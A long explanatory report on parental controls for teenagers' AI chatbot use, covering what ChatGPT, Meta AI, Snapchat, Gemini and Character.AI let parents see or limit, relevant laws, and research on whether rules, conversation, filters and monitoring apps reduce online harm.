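# Do parental restrictions on AI chatbots protect teenagers or backfire?

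## What can parents restrict, see or be told about a teenager's chatbot use?

Parental controls for AI chatbots are settings that let a parent limit, observe or be alerted about a child's chatbot use. OpenAI introduced its first set for ChatGPT in September 2025, and Meta announced its own the following month. By December 2026, the parent of a teenager aged 13 to 17 could, depending on the product, shut the chatbot off at night, disable individual features, see a list of the subjects the teenager had raised, or get a message when the company judged a conversation dangerous. None of the products described below lets a parent read the conversations.

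People disagree about whether these settings make teenagers safer. Supporters expect them to reduce the harmful material teenagers see and to alert an adult to a crisis in time. Critics fear that monitored teenagers will move to another account or chatbot and stop confiding in anyone.

### How many teenagers use chatbots, and for what

Most American teenagers have used an AI chatbot. In March 2026, the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates media for families. It found that 71% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds had used a chatbot. Common Sense Media published a second national survey, of 1,211 young people, in October. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least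 weekly. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reports that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025 and found that 64% had used a chatbot and more than one in four did so daily. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the difference between their results is a poor measure of growth in use.

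Teenagers' most common uses for chatbots are looking things up and getting help with schoolwork. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 57% of teenagers had used a chatbot to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. Far fewer, 12%, had used one for emotional support, according to Pew's full report, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026).

Common Sense Media asked a broader question and got a much higher figure. Of the young people who used AI, 37% had at some time discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or just under a third of everyone in the sample. Wording probably explains a good part of the difference, since a teenager who complains to ChatGPT about a friend may not think of that as emotional support. Questions about health or the body were more common, asked by 60% of AI users aged 13 to 15 and 75% of those aged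 16 and 17. Companies have built filters and alerts mostly for personal conversations like these, and much less for homework.

### Restricting, talking and checking

Researchers use the term parental mediation for anything parents do to manage a child's media use. Restrictive mediation means setting rules and technical limits on time, content or features, such as blocking ChatGPT from ten at night until seven in the morning. Active mediation means talking with a child about what they do and encounter online. Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* offers questions for starting these conversations, written with the Cyberbullying Research Center, including whether the teenager would tell the parent if an AI made them uncomfortable. Monitoring means checking what a teenager does online, by hand or with software, with or without their knowledge. For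 example, a parent might look at the list of topics their teenager has raised with Meta's chatbot that week.

In practice, monitoring and conversation can overlap. Meta advises parents to look at the topic list with their teenager, so that the monitoring tool starts a conversation. But parents can also use the tool without having that conversation. In a Common Sense Media survey, 43% of 13- to 17-year-olds said no parent had spoken to them about using AI safely.

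Parental settings in chatbot products fall into limits, visibility and alerts. Limits are restrictive mediation built into software, such as blocked hours, content filters and disabled features. Visibility covers whatever a parent can look up at will, such as time spent or a topic summary (a list of subjects without the messages). A safety alert is a message telling the parent that the teenager's activity suggests serious danger. Alerts are an unusual form of monitoring because the company examines the conversations and tells the parent only about the exceptions. If a parent gets no alerts for a year, either nothing serious happened or the company missed it, and the parent can't tell which.

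### ChatGPT

ChatGPT has two layers of settings for teenagers: one applies automatically and the other needs a parent's involvement. OpenAI launched the automatic layer, ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that this layer covers anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, and anyone whose behaviour leads the company's age prediction software to estimate that they are under 18. It handles self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content more strictly, and reminds users to take breaks. Teenagers cannot turn off the filter for sensitive content, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

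To use ChatGPT's parental controls, a parent and teenager must first link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other must accept it. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent at a time, so if the parents live apart, only one of them receives the alerts directly. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* listed the settings below at the start of December 2026.

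Quiet hours are the only setting that blocks ChatGPT completely, and parents can schedule as many periods a day as they choose. During study hours, ChatGPT stays available, but new chats begin in study mode, which guides the teenager through a problem with hints and questions. Since July 2026, parents have also been able to make study mode the default for new chats at any hour, a change OpenAI announced in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). All of these settings are off by default.

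Parents can also individually turn off voice conversations, image generation, ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, the use of the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and a built-in browser that visits websites on the user's behalf. These are on by default, though memory may be off in some regions. Linking the accounts without changing the settings therefore doesn't block any features or limit the hours when the teenager can use ChatGPT.

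Some of the switches are narrower than their names suggest. Turning off Health disconnects fitness or medical data and deletes what ChatGPT had synced, but the teenager can still ask health questions in an ordinary chat. The filter for sensitive content reduces graphic material, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and extreme beauty ideals. It is on by default, so a parent can only switch it off, where OpenAI allows this, and doing so does not turn the account into an adult one.

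The alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, and OpenAI sends them in a short list of cases:

- trained reviewers have identified a serious self-harm concern;
- trained reviewers have identified behaviour that may point to disordered eating;
- OpenAI has permanently closed the account over conversations about acts of violence.

OpenAI is gradually adding notices to parents for milder steps, when it ends a conversation or suspends an account over a serious concern about violence. The message briefly describes the type of concern and lists some sources of help. It never contains the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff will not give a transcript to a parent who asks. OpenAI warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss things. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute received no alerts on newly linked accounts.

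Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does it, OpenAI tells the parent, but the parent can no longer manage the settings and the alerts stop. A 15-year-old who thinks quiet hours start too early therefore cannot change them, but can end the parent's control over the settings by unlinking. The link ends automatically when OpenAI concludes that the account holder is 18.

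### Meta AI

Unlike OpenAI, Meta gives parents an ongoing view of the subjects their teenagers discuss with its AI. It introduced these topic summaries in April 2026, starting in five countries, for parents who already use its supervision tools on Instagram, Facebook or Messenger, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*. On 5 October it began extending them to the separate Meta AI app, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026).

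The parent sees up to ten topics from the past seven days, but not the teenager's messages or the chatbot's replies. The teenager can see the same list. The categories are very broad. In one of Meta's own examples, a question about how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him appears as "Relationships". If a teenager asks about any part of a category, the parent sees all of its possible sub-topics. "Health and Well-being" is shown with physical health, emotional health, healthcare and substance use, whether the teenager asked about a sprained ankle or a drinking problem. Very short messages may not produce a topic, but a question that Meta AI refuses to answer still counts, so a parent may learn that the subject came up.

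In July 2026 Meta began alerting parents who supervise a teenager on Instagram if the teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with Meta AI (Meta, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, 2026). An AI system flags the conversation, and a person reviews it before the alert goes out. Meta still alerts the parent when the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and it accepts that some parents will be alarmed unnecessarily. The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, with the rest of the world due by the end of the year. In late October Meta announced parent alerts for repeated self-harm searches on Facebook too (Bell, *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*, 2026).

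Meta's limits are coarser than OpenAI's. Every teenager starts in a content setting modelled on films for ages 13 and up, and parents can choose a stricter one, Limited Content, in which Meta AI declines a wider range of requests. Parents can also cap total time on the app. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, put the lowest cap at 15 minutes a day, including time spent talking to AI. They also promised that parents would be able to turn off AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities, while the general assistant stayed available. In January 2026, however, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until it had built a new version.

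### Snapchat, Gemini and Character.AI

Snapchat's maker, Snap (2026), says parents can turn off the app's chatbot, My AI, through Family Center, its set of tools for parents. They can also see how much time their teenager spends on Snapchat, who the teenager's friends are and who they have recently been in touch with, but not what anyone wrote. Snap mentions no topic summaries or safety alerts for conversations with My AI. Michigan Public (2022) reported that both parent and teenager had to opt in when Family Center opened that year.

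For children under 13, or the equivalent age in other countries, Google keeps its chatbot, Gemini, off until a parent enables it in Family Link, Google's app for supervising children's accounts. The parent gets an email when the child first uses it. Google says it applies extra content filters for all minors who are signed in, but acknowledges that the filters are imperfect. Its guide for parents describes no topic summaries or safety alerts for a 15-year-old's conversations. *Google Backtracks on Teen Parental Controls After Public Backlash* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported that Google revised its Family Link policy in January after parents discovered that the company had been emailing children about to turn 13 to explain how they could end supervision.

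In March 2025, Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, introduced a weekly email showing parents how long their teenager had spent on the service and with which characters, again without the messages. In November 2025 it withdrew open-ended chat from all users under 18, so parents could no longer choose to allow it.

| Product | What the parent sees or is told | What the teenager can change | On by default |
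|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Alerts about self-harm, disordered eating and some violence cases; no topics or messages | Can unlink at any time, and the parent is told; cannot alter settings the parent manages | Sensitive-content filter; most features; alerts once linked. Quiet hours and study settings are off |
| Meta AI | Up to ten topics from the past seven days; alerts about suicide and self-harm; no messages | Sees the same topics; Meta's guide offers no way to hide one | 13+ content setting. Topics and alerts need supervision; Limited Content is the parent's choice |
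| Snapchat (My AI) | Time on the app, friends and recent contacts; no messages | Can decline to join Family Center | My AI is available until a parent disables it |
| Gemini, ages 13 to 17 | No topics or alerts in Google's guide | Added filters depend on being signed in | Added filters for signed-in minors |

### What the law requires

American law gives parents the clearest rights over children under 13. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from these children, but the requirement doesn't extend to teenagers. The best-known chatbot law for teenagers is California's Senate Bill 243, which has been in force since January 2026 and covers companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be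 minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. They must also take steps against sexually explicit material. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a crisis procedure and regular reminders. As enacted, neither law requires companies to offer parents linked accounts, topic summaries or alerts. State legislators have since introduced many more chatbot bills, some of which include parental controls, so the rules may differ between states.

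### What would count as protecting or backfiring

A parental control protects teenagers if they come to less harm than they would have without it, and backfires if it leaves them worse off, for instance because they hide more and ask for help less. The same control can do both. A filter might block a lot of bad advice, but a girl might also stop mentioning how she feels because of the alerts that come with it. Researchers therefore need to measure several outcomes and compare them with those in similar families that do not use the control.

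The most direct measure is exposure to harm, meaning how often a teenager encounters dangerous advice or unsuitable material. In the Common Sense Media survey, 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 said a chatbot had shown or told them something that was not okay or not meant for their age. A good filter should lower that figure without much overblocking, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Wellbeing, including mood and loneliness, matters more but is harder to attribute to any setting. Of the young people who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots.

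Circumvention means getting around a control by unlinking the teenager's account from the parent's, opening a second account, claiming to be an adult or using a different chatbot. Researchers can count these cases, but they will undercount teenagers who are good at concealment, which means deliberately hiding activity or information from parents. They can measure trust with questionnaires that ask whether teenagers think their parents respect their privacy and would react fairly to bad news.

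Trust matters partly because it makes it possible for teenagers to tell their parents personal things of their own accord. Of the roughly 140 young people in the survey who had seen something unsuitable from a chatbot, only 33% told a trusted adult about the latest occasion and 53% did not. The share who tell an adult should rise if controls prompt more conversations at home and fall if they feel like spying.

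How much teenagers confide in a chatbot is the hardest outcome to interpret. Among those who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, a quarter said they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do. Alerts might make such a teenager stop confiding in ChatGPT. If he talks to his mother or a school counsellor instead, the control has probably helped him. But if he talks to nobody, he has lost an outlet and his parents no longer get the alerts. A study that records only what teenagers type can't distinguish these cases, so researchers also have to ask whom else they told.

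## Do rules reduce online harm, and does talking work better?

Rules and conversation seem to help with different things, and neither helps much. In surveys, teenagers whose parents restrict their media use tend to spend less time on it, and those whose parents talk with them about it report a little less cyberbullying. For contact with strangers, the evidence favors rules over conversation. The average relationship between either approach and addiction-like use is close to zero. The studies below examined television, games, the web and social media, but not chatbots.

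*Reducing Harm From Media* (Chen and Shi, 2019), one of the broadest comparisons, is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 52 earlier studies with 74,159 participants. Restriction was more strongly correlated than talking with children spending less time on media. But talking or using the medium together was more strongly correlated than restriction with lower media-related risks. These findings are correlations because most research of this kind asks families what they do and what has happened to them, without changing anything.

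Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in *How parental mediation relates to digital device use*, a survey of 1,235 pupils in grades 4 to 8 and their parents in Chengdu, China. Pupils with more restrictive parents spent less time on devices and used them less for entertainment. Pupils whose parents talked with them about devices, or used devices with them, got on better with their parents.

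### Problematic internet use

Researchers call internet use problematic when a person cannot hold back from it despite the harm it does. Typical symptoms are losing control over time spent online, thinking about little else and fighting with family about it. *The associations of adolescent problematic internet use with parenting* (Lukavská, Hrabec and colleagues, 2022, *Addictive Behaviors*) is a meta-analysis of 40 reports on problematic use, with 91,312 participants. It covers both what parents did about the internet and how they brought up their children in general.

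| What parents do | Pooled correlation with problematic use | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show warmth | −0.17 | −0.20 to −0.13 | 24 |
| Supervise and discipline in general | −0.10 | −0.18 to −0.01 | 10 |
| Combine warmth with firm control | −0.12 | −0.21 to −0.02 | 8 |
| Talk about internet use (active mediation) | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.02 | 11 |
| Restrict internet use (restrictive mediation) | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.11 | 16 |

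A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means two things do not rise or fall together. A negative correlation here means fewer symptoms where parents talk or restrict more. The correlations for talking and restricting are both too close to zero to distinguish from no relationship.

Even the link between parental warmth and problematic use is small. If warmth and symptoms both follow a bell curve, about 45 of 100 teenagers from the half with the warmer parents would fall in the worse half for problematic use, compared with 55 of 100 from the other half. The same calculation gives 49 and 51 for talking about the internet, and practically no gap for restriction. No parent could notice a difference like that at home, but across a whole country the difference for warmth would add up to many teenagers.

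An average near zero can also result from large effects in opposite directions. Lukavská and colleagues calculated where the correlation might fall in a new population. The range was −0.41 to 0.42 for restriction and a narrower −0.17 to 0.13 for talking. At the favourable end for restriction, about 37 of 100 teenagers with stricter parents would be in the worse half for problematic use, and at the unfavourable end about 64 would be. Rules may therefore still make a difference in some families, but researchers cannot yet predict in which families they will go with fewer symptoms and in which with more.

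The results vary partly because of how restriction and talking were measured. Every study in the meta-analysis used its own questionnaire for both, and some counted checking up on the child as restriction while others counted only rules. Kuldas, Sargioti and colleagues (2021) found the same inconsistency more widely in *A Review and Content Validation of 10 Measurement Scales for Parental Mediation*. Logging into a child's account to read messages counted as restrictive mediation in one study and as "active tracking" in another. Some researchers classed technical controls as a way of enabling children to use the internet well. A parent who keeps phones out of the bedroom and a parent who secretly reads messages can therefore be placed in the same category, although a teenager would see their behaviour very differently.

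Other meta-analyses also found weak relationships. Collier and colleagues (2016) pooled 57 studies of media time, aggression, substance use and sexual behaviour, and found an overall correlation of −0.06 with restriction. Talking had no significant correlation overall, but it was correlated with less aggression (−0.08), less sexual behaviour (−0.06) and less substance use (−0.11). Fam and colleagues (2022) pooled 41 studies of problematic media use and, like Lukavská and colleagues, found no significant correlation with restriction, but they did find one with talking.

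The newest synthesis, by Tan and colleagues (2025), covers 88 studies from 2008 to 2024. According to Wang (2026), in *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries*, Tan and colleagues found that "positive mediation" had the strongest link to good digital outcomes, while parents and children using media together was most protective against bad ones. They concluded that no single approach suits every purpose. A conference paper, *Meta-Analysis of the Associations between Digital Parenting and Children's Positive Digital Well-being*, also reports that positive mediation had the strongest link to good outcomes, based on 639 results, also from 88 studies. However, good outcomes don't rule out harm, since a teenager can be skilled and confident online and still see a lot of unpleasant material.

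### Cyberbullying

Research on cyberbullying shows the clearest advantage for talking over rules, but the advantage is small. *The Interactive Effects of Parental Mediation Strategies in Preventing Cyberbullying* (2023) describes a survey of 642 Chinese secondary-school students aged 13 to 18 and one parent of each. The parents reported how often they talked about the dangers of social media, set limits, and looked at their child's posts after adding the child as a friend. The students reported how often they had bullied someone online or been bullied online themselves.

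Students whose parents talked to them more than average scored 1.37 for victimisation on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.49 for the other students. For bullying others, the scores were 1.06 and 1.10. Talking accounted for less than 2% of the variation in victimisation and less than 1% of the variation in bullying. Restriction had no significant relationship with either. Students whose parents looked at their posts were slightly more likely to bully others, but no more likely to be victims.

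When the researchers compared combinations of approaches, cyberbullying was lowest where parents talked a lot with their children, often looked at their posts and set few restrictions. Yet looking at posts was associated with more bullying when the researchers considered it separately. Students may mind it less when their parents also discuss what they see. Or some parents may have started looking because of an incident, which would help explain the overall link between looking and bullying. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also recruited whoever was willing to take part and used only two questions each to measure bullying others and being bullied, so this result needs to be repeated elsewhere before parents rely on it.

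The evidence on whether rules reduce online harm is mixed. *Parental mediation and the use of social networks*, a systematic review, lists two studies in which restriction was associated with less bullying of others, and one in which parental control had no relationship with being bullied.

### Contact with strangers and sexual material

Restriction often works better than talking when the risk is contact with strangers. The best-known early result comes from *Parental Mediation of Children's Internet Use* (Livingstone and Helsper, 2008), which analysed a British survey from early 2004, when teenagers talked to strangers in chat rooms. Among 12- to 17-year-olds who went online at least weekly, 36% knew someone they talked to only online, 9% had met in person someone they first met online, and 41% had ended up on a pornographic site by accident.

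Livingstone and Helsper found that teenagers whose parents restricted contact with other users, for instance by banning chat rooms or instant messaging, encountered fewer risks. Active co-use, which was much more popular with parents, was not associated with fewer risks. Active co-use included talking about the internet, sitting nearby and watching the screen, but also bans on giving out personal information or buying things, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of talking, although some people take it as evidence that talking fails. The restrictions also had a drawback, since a teenager banned from instant messaging could not use it to talk to school friends.

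Dedkova and Mýlek (2022), in *Parental mediation of online interactions and its relation to adolescents’ contacts*, used more specific measures. They asked 1,031 Czech pupils aged 11 to 17 about rules and advice that dealt only with talking to people online. Rules and advice were each associated with fewer contacts with new people, but when the researchers put both into one statistical model, only rules still were. Pupils with stricter rules also thought that talking to people they didn't know was more dangerous, and pupils who thought so did it less, which may explain the link.

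Rules and advice had a correlation of 0.81 in this survey, so very few families used one without the other. The estimates of their separate contributions depend on those few families, which makes them a weak basis for choosing between rules and advice. Dedkova and Mýlek also counted contacts with new people, most of which do no harm. Advice might help a teenager choose whom to talk to, or block someone who turns nasty, without reducing the number of contacts.

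Other researchers have found the opposite. Dedkova and Mýlek cite a study by Shin and Ismail (2014) in which teenagers with more restrictive parents added more strangers on social media, while those whose parents talked to them added fewer. These results probably transfer poorly to chatbots, because a chatbot isn't a person. A rule against talking to strangers protects a teenager from people with bad intentions, but a 14-year-old who asks ChatGPT about self-harm faces a different danger.

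Evidence on sexual material is harder to isolate, because researchers often add it to a general count of risks. EU Kids Online's *How can parents support children's internet safety?* (2012) used such a count in a survey of 25,142 children aged 9 to 16 in 25 countries. Children whose parents restricted their internet use met fewer risks, but they also did less online and had weaker digital skills. Children whose parents talked with them about the internet and took part in what they did there also met fewer risks and experienced less harm from them, while doing more online and having stronger skills. The difference between risk and harm may matter for chatbots too, because even a good filter will let some things through, and a teenager who has talked about them beforehand may cope better. Surveys like this one cannot show whether the conversations produced the skill or whether parents find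 it easier to talk with a child who already has it.

### Mental health

Studies of general wellbeing give little reason to choose between rules and talk, because most parents who do one also do the other. Wang analysed answers from 9,881 young people in Estonia, Finland, Germany, Italy, Poland and Portugal, collected in three yearly waves from 2021 to 2023. Instead of measuring rules and conversation separately, Wang sorted the young people into groups by how much of each they reported. Three groups emerged:

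- 40% had parents who did little of either;
- 35% had parents who did a moderate amount of both;
- 24% had parents who did a lot of both.

No group combined strict rules with little conversation, or loose rules with a lot of conversation. Young people whose parents were least involved did worse than the other two groups on six measures of wellbeing, including life satisfaction, family support and negative mood. The other two groups differed much less from each other. On this evidence, some parental involvement goes with better wellbeing than almost none, but involvement beyond a moderate level makes little further difference.

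The direction of causation is again uncertain. A teenager who gets on well with her parents is likely to report more family support and to notice or welcome their interest in what she does online. A parent may also give up on a teenager who is miserable and refuses to talk.

Swiss data slightly complicate these findings. Mayen and Camerini (2025), in *Exploring parental mediation trajectories and their associations with mental health and autonomy*, followed 717 adolescents and also found three groups. According to Wang, adolescents with moderately involved parents felt least free to run their own lives, even compared with those whose parents both enforced rules and engaged with them. Mayen and Camerini suggest that clear rules from an engaged parent may support autonomy better than vague, inconsistent ones.

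### When trouble comes before the rule

Most of the correlations above come from surveys taken at one moment, so they can't show whether the rules or the problems came first. Parents often make a rule because something has gone wrong. The families with the strictest rules may therefore include many of the teenagers with the worst problems, which can make a helpful rule look harmful.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 100 start losing sleep to a game. The parents of 60 of them notice and ban the game after 10 p.m. The parents of 180 of the other 900 have the same ban, for no particular reason. The ban helps 20 of the 60 recover, and nobody recovers without it. A researcher then surveys all 1,000 teenagers.

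| | Teenagers | Still losing sleep | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the ban | 240 | 40 | 17% |
| Without the ban | 760 | 40 | 5% |

In this example, teenagers with the ban are about three times as likely to be losing sleep as those without it, and the correlation between the ban and lost sleep is 0.18. Yet the ban harmed no one and reduced the number losing sleep from 100 to 80. To detect that benefit, the researcher would have had to know who was losing sleep before the parents acted.

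Livingstone and Helsper found that, for most activities, teenagers whose parents reported a ban were either less likely than other teenagers to do the banned thing or no more likely. The exception was giving out personal information, which teenagers were slightly more likely to have done if their parents said they had banned it (a correlation of 0.11). Livingstone and Helsper suggested that some parents introduced the ban after finding out that their teenager had given out information. When teenagers themselves reported whether there was a ban, the correlation was −0.18. That may be because a rule works only if the teenager knows about it, or because teenagers who follow a rule are more likely to remember it.

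Reverse causation can also make a useless rule look effective. If parents drop their rules once a teenager's use is out of control, the families that still have rules will be those with few problems. Reverse causation therefore doesn't justify assuming that restriction works better than the surveys suggest. To find the direction of the bias, researchers have to follow families over time and see whether parents add or drop rules when problems start.

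### Following the same families over time

Geurts, Vossen and colleagues did this in the Netherlands for *Bidirectional Within-Family Effects of Restrictive Mediation Practices* (2024). They surveyed 1,928 pupils aged 10 to 16 in early 2016 and again in 2017 and 2018. The pupils reported symptoms of problematic social media use, such as being unable to think of anything else, and two kinds of parental restriction. Rules were standing arrangements, for example about taking a phone to bed. Reactive restrictions were on-the-spot interventions, such as a parent telling the pupil to switch the phone off now.

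The researchers compared each pupil with his or her own usual level, rather than comparing strict families with lenient ones. Families differ in many ways, including income, temperament and how well everyone gets on, and any of these could produce a correlation between strictness and problems. The researchers tested whether pupils whose parents became stricter than usual had fewer symptoms a year later than would be expected for them. They also tested whether parents changed what they did after a pupil's symptoms rose.

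When a pupil's symptoms rose above the expected level, parents intervened on the spot more often a year later (a standardised effect of about 0.25) and had fewer standing rules (about −0.25). Both effects are large by the benchmarks the researchers used, which set the threshold at 0.12. The researchers suggest that parents lose faith in rules that don't seem to work and fall back on telling the teenager to stop. Changes in rules or in on-the-spot restrictions did not predict a later rise or fall in symptoms.

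In the first wave of the Dutch data, pupils with more rules had fewer symptoms (a correlation of −0.16), and pupils who faced more reactive restrictions had more (0.18). The later waves suggest that much of both patterns could come from parents responding to the pupils' behaviour, so a one-off survey could overstate both how much rules protect and how much reactive restrictions backfire. These biases run in opposite directions, so a study that combines rules and reactive restrictions into one measure could easily report a correlation near zero.

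However, the Dutch result doesn't prove that restrictions do nothing, because the estimates were imprecise. For reactive restrictions, the standard error is consistent with anything from a reduction in symptoms of about 0.14, which would count as large, to an increase of about 0.06. Survey waves a year apart would also miss a benefit that lasted only a few weeks. Only 712 pupils remained in the third wave, mostly because whole classes or schools had dropped out, and those who stayed had started with fewer symptoms. The method controls for stable differences between families, but not for changes during the study, such as a divorce or a new school.

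Geurts and colleagues also cite a longitudinal study by Koning and colleagues (2018), in which rules had a marginally significant protective effect for girls only. That study compared families with one another, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when a family changes its rules.

Restrictions on chatbots can also be standing rules, such as ChatGPT's scheduled quiet hours, or reactive, such as taking away the phone mid-conversation. If parents behave as the Dutch parents did, many will turn on the controls only once they are worried, and the first surveys will find chatbot controls in families that already had trouble.

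### Programmes for parents

Experiments could show whether parents' actions affect online harm or harm prompts parents to act. If researchers randomly assigned families to set rules, have regular conversations or carry on as before, the groups would start out alike on average, so later differences would reflect what the parents did. The closest research is on programmes that teach parents how to keep children safe online.

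Zgambo et al. (2025) reviewed 11 studies of such programmes published between 2012 and 2024 and combined the results of eight. Parents' knowledge and skills improved, and both parents and children spent less time on screens. The studies mostly measured screen time and bullying, and the reviewers asked for research on other dangers. The programmes' effects on contact with strangers, sexual material and bad advice are largely untested.

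These results suggest that parents can change what happens at home, but they don't show whether rules or talking works better. A course that improves a parent's general knowledge and skills may lead to new limits, better conversations and less time on the parent's own phone, and any of these could explain a drop in the child's screen time. Screen time is also a poor measure of the chatbot conversations that worry parents, since a teenager can get dangerous advice in five minutes.

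### Younger and older teenagers

Parents relax their rules and talk less about the internet as teenagers get older. In all six countries Wang studied, the share of young people whose parents did little of either rose over two years, by between 12 percentage points in Portugal and 25 in Italy. Once parents had withdrawn, they rarely became involved again. The pandemic may have exaggerated the trend, and many participants dropped out of the study, but Livingstone and Helsper had earlier found that parents in Britain also withdrew.

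Restriction may work worse for older teenagers, but the evidence is uncertain. Lukavská and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between restriction and problematic use in samples older than 14, so teenagers with stricter parents tended to have more symptoms. The correlation was 0.03 in younger samples and −0.08 in samples that mixed the ages. The researchers concluded that restriction may be counterproductive for older adolescents and that parents should use it cautiously with them.

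However, the figure for older teenagers is based on only three samples, all from two reports on problematic gaming in Asia. Across all ages, restriction had an unfavourable correlation with gaming (0.16) and a slightly favourable one with general internet use (−0.08), though the difference was not statistically significant. The result for older teenagers might therefore be specific to gaming, or it might reflect parents imposing restrictions because their child already games heavily. The size of the correlation for older teenagers is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.44.

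Fam and colleagues provide better evidence for an age difference. Lukavská and colleagues report that Fam's team found restriction was linked to less media use in samples of children and of mixed ages, but not in samples of adolescents alone. Chen and Shi also found that age altered how strongly restriction and talking were related to time and risk. The conference paper on positive digital wellbeing found no difference by age, but it looked at benefits, not harm. In one study in *Parental mediation and the use of social networks*, restriction was linked to more contacts with other people online among children and fewer among adolescents, the reverse of the usual expectation.

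Rules could lose force for several reasons. A 12-year-old may accept that parents decide how long she is online, but a 16-year-old is more likely to see it as her own business. Older teenagers also have more money, more devices and more friends who can help them get round a limit. Geurts and colleagues also raise the possibility that rules work best before a habit has formed. Most Dutch children get their first smartphone from the age of nine, so the pupils in their study had probably been online for years when it began. In research on alcohol, strict rules mainly protected adolescents who had not yet started drinking. If chatbots are similar, a limit set when a 13-year-old opens a first account is more likely to help than the same limit imposed on a 16-year-old who has used ChatGPT every day for three years.

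## Do filters and monitoring apps make teenagers safer?

Filters probably spare a few teenagers some sexual material, and nobody has shown that monitoring apps make teenagers safer. Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone (2023) analysed 40 studies in *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* Some of these studies linked the tools to benefits, some to harm, and others to no change. Alkhalifah and Bukar (2026), summarising the review in *A matter of child monitoring*, add that it found little support for relying on the software alone. Parents valued the software most as one part of a good relationship with their child.

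Unlike a household rule, software works whether or not the teenager agrees with it, but only where someone has installed it. It also makes mistakes that a parent would not.

### What the software does

A filter blocks web pages and search results that look unsuitable. It can run on the home broadband connection, on the phone or in the browser. *Parents' Survey* (Tutor, 2025) covers 1,001 American parents who use filters. Of these, 54% relied on tools built into the device, such as Apple's Screen Time, and 38% on browser filters such as Google SafeSearch. Smaller numbers had installed separate software, paid or free. A time limiter locks the phone or certain apps after a set number of minutes or at set hours. A monitoring app runs in the background on the teenager's phone and sends the parent a record of activity through an app or website. Some monitoring apps also scan messages for signs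 of suicide risk.

A broadband filter covers every device on the home Wi-Fi but stops working when the phone switches to mobile data. A chatbot's own parental controls work on any phone where the teenager uses the same account, but they don't cover other chatbots.

Most safety apps give parents a lot of power and teenagers very little. For *Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation* (2017), Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues searched the Google Play store in spring 2016 for apps meant to keep teenagers safe online, installed 75 and recorded every feature. (A university press release, *Online security apps focus on parental control, not teen self-regulation* (2017), gives the number as 74.) They found 42 different features, which appeared 382 times in total across the apps. Of these instances, 89% served parental control and 11% helped teenagers manage their own behaviour.

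Parental control mostly meant monitoring (44% of all instances) and restriction (43%). The most common tools were website blocking (60% of the apps), activity reports for parents (59%) and app blocking (52%). Features for teenagers were mainly emergency buttons and educational material. The researchers found only one feature in the 75 apps that supported conversation between parent and child. It was in SafeKiddo, which let teenagers ask for more time or for access to a blocked app, and parents could agree or refuse.

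The monitoring was also detailed. About a quarter of the apps logged text messages, and several let the parent read every one. For any given activity, no more than 3% of the apps gave the parent only a summary. Meta's topic lists and OpenAI's alerts leave out the messages, so they are much less intrusive than most of these apps, and teenagers may object to them less.

An audit of features shows what developers built, but not which features parents switched on or whether any of them worked.

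### Do home filters keep out sexual material?

The best result for filters comes from a time when families shared a computer. Ybarra, Finkelhor and colleagues (2009), in *Associations between blocking, monitoring, and filtering software on the home computer*, used a 2005 telephone survey of one caregiver and one child aged 10 to 17 in each of 800 American households. According to Wisniewski and colleagues, the odds of a young person seeing unwanted sexual material were 65% lower where the home computer had parental control software. If 30 in 100 teenagers would see such material without the software, about 13 would see it with the software. However, Livingstone and Helsper's British survey from the year before found no significant difference in exposure to pornography or violence where parents used technical restrictions.

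Later studies, from the smartphone era, are less encouraging. In *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents*, Przybylski and Nash (2017) analysed interviews with 515 British adolescents aged 12 to 15 and their caregivers. Of the caregivers, 115 used the filter that came with their broadband, 277 did not, and 123 didn't know whether they did. About one in seven adolescents reported at least one of seven bad experiences online in the past year.

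None of the seven experiences was significantly rarer in homes with filters, and one, feeling pressured to share photos or personal information, was more common there. Przybylski and Nash also calculated how much more likely the data were if filters do nothing than if they help. The ratio ranged from 1.4, which is hardly evidence either way, to 12, depending on the experience.

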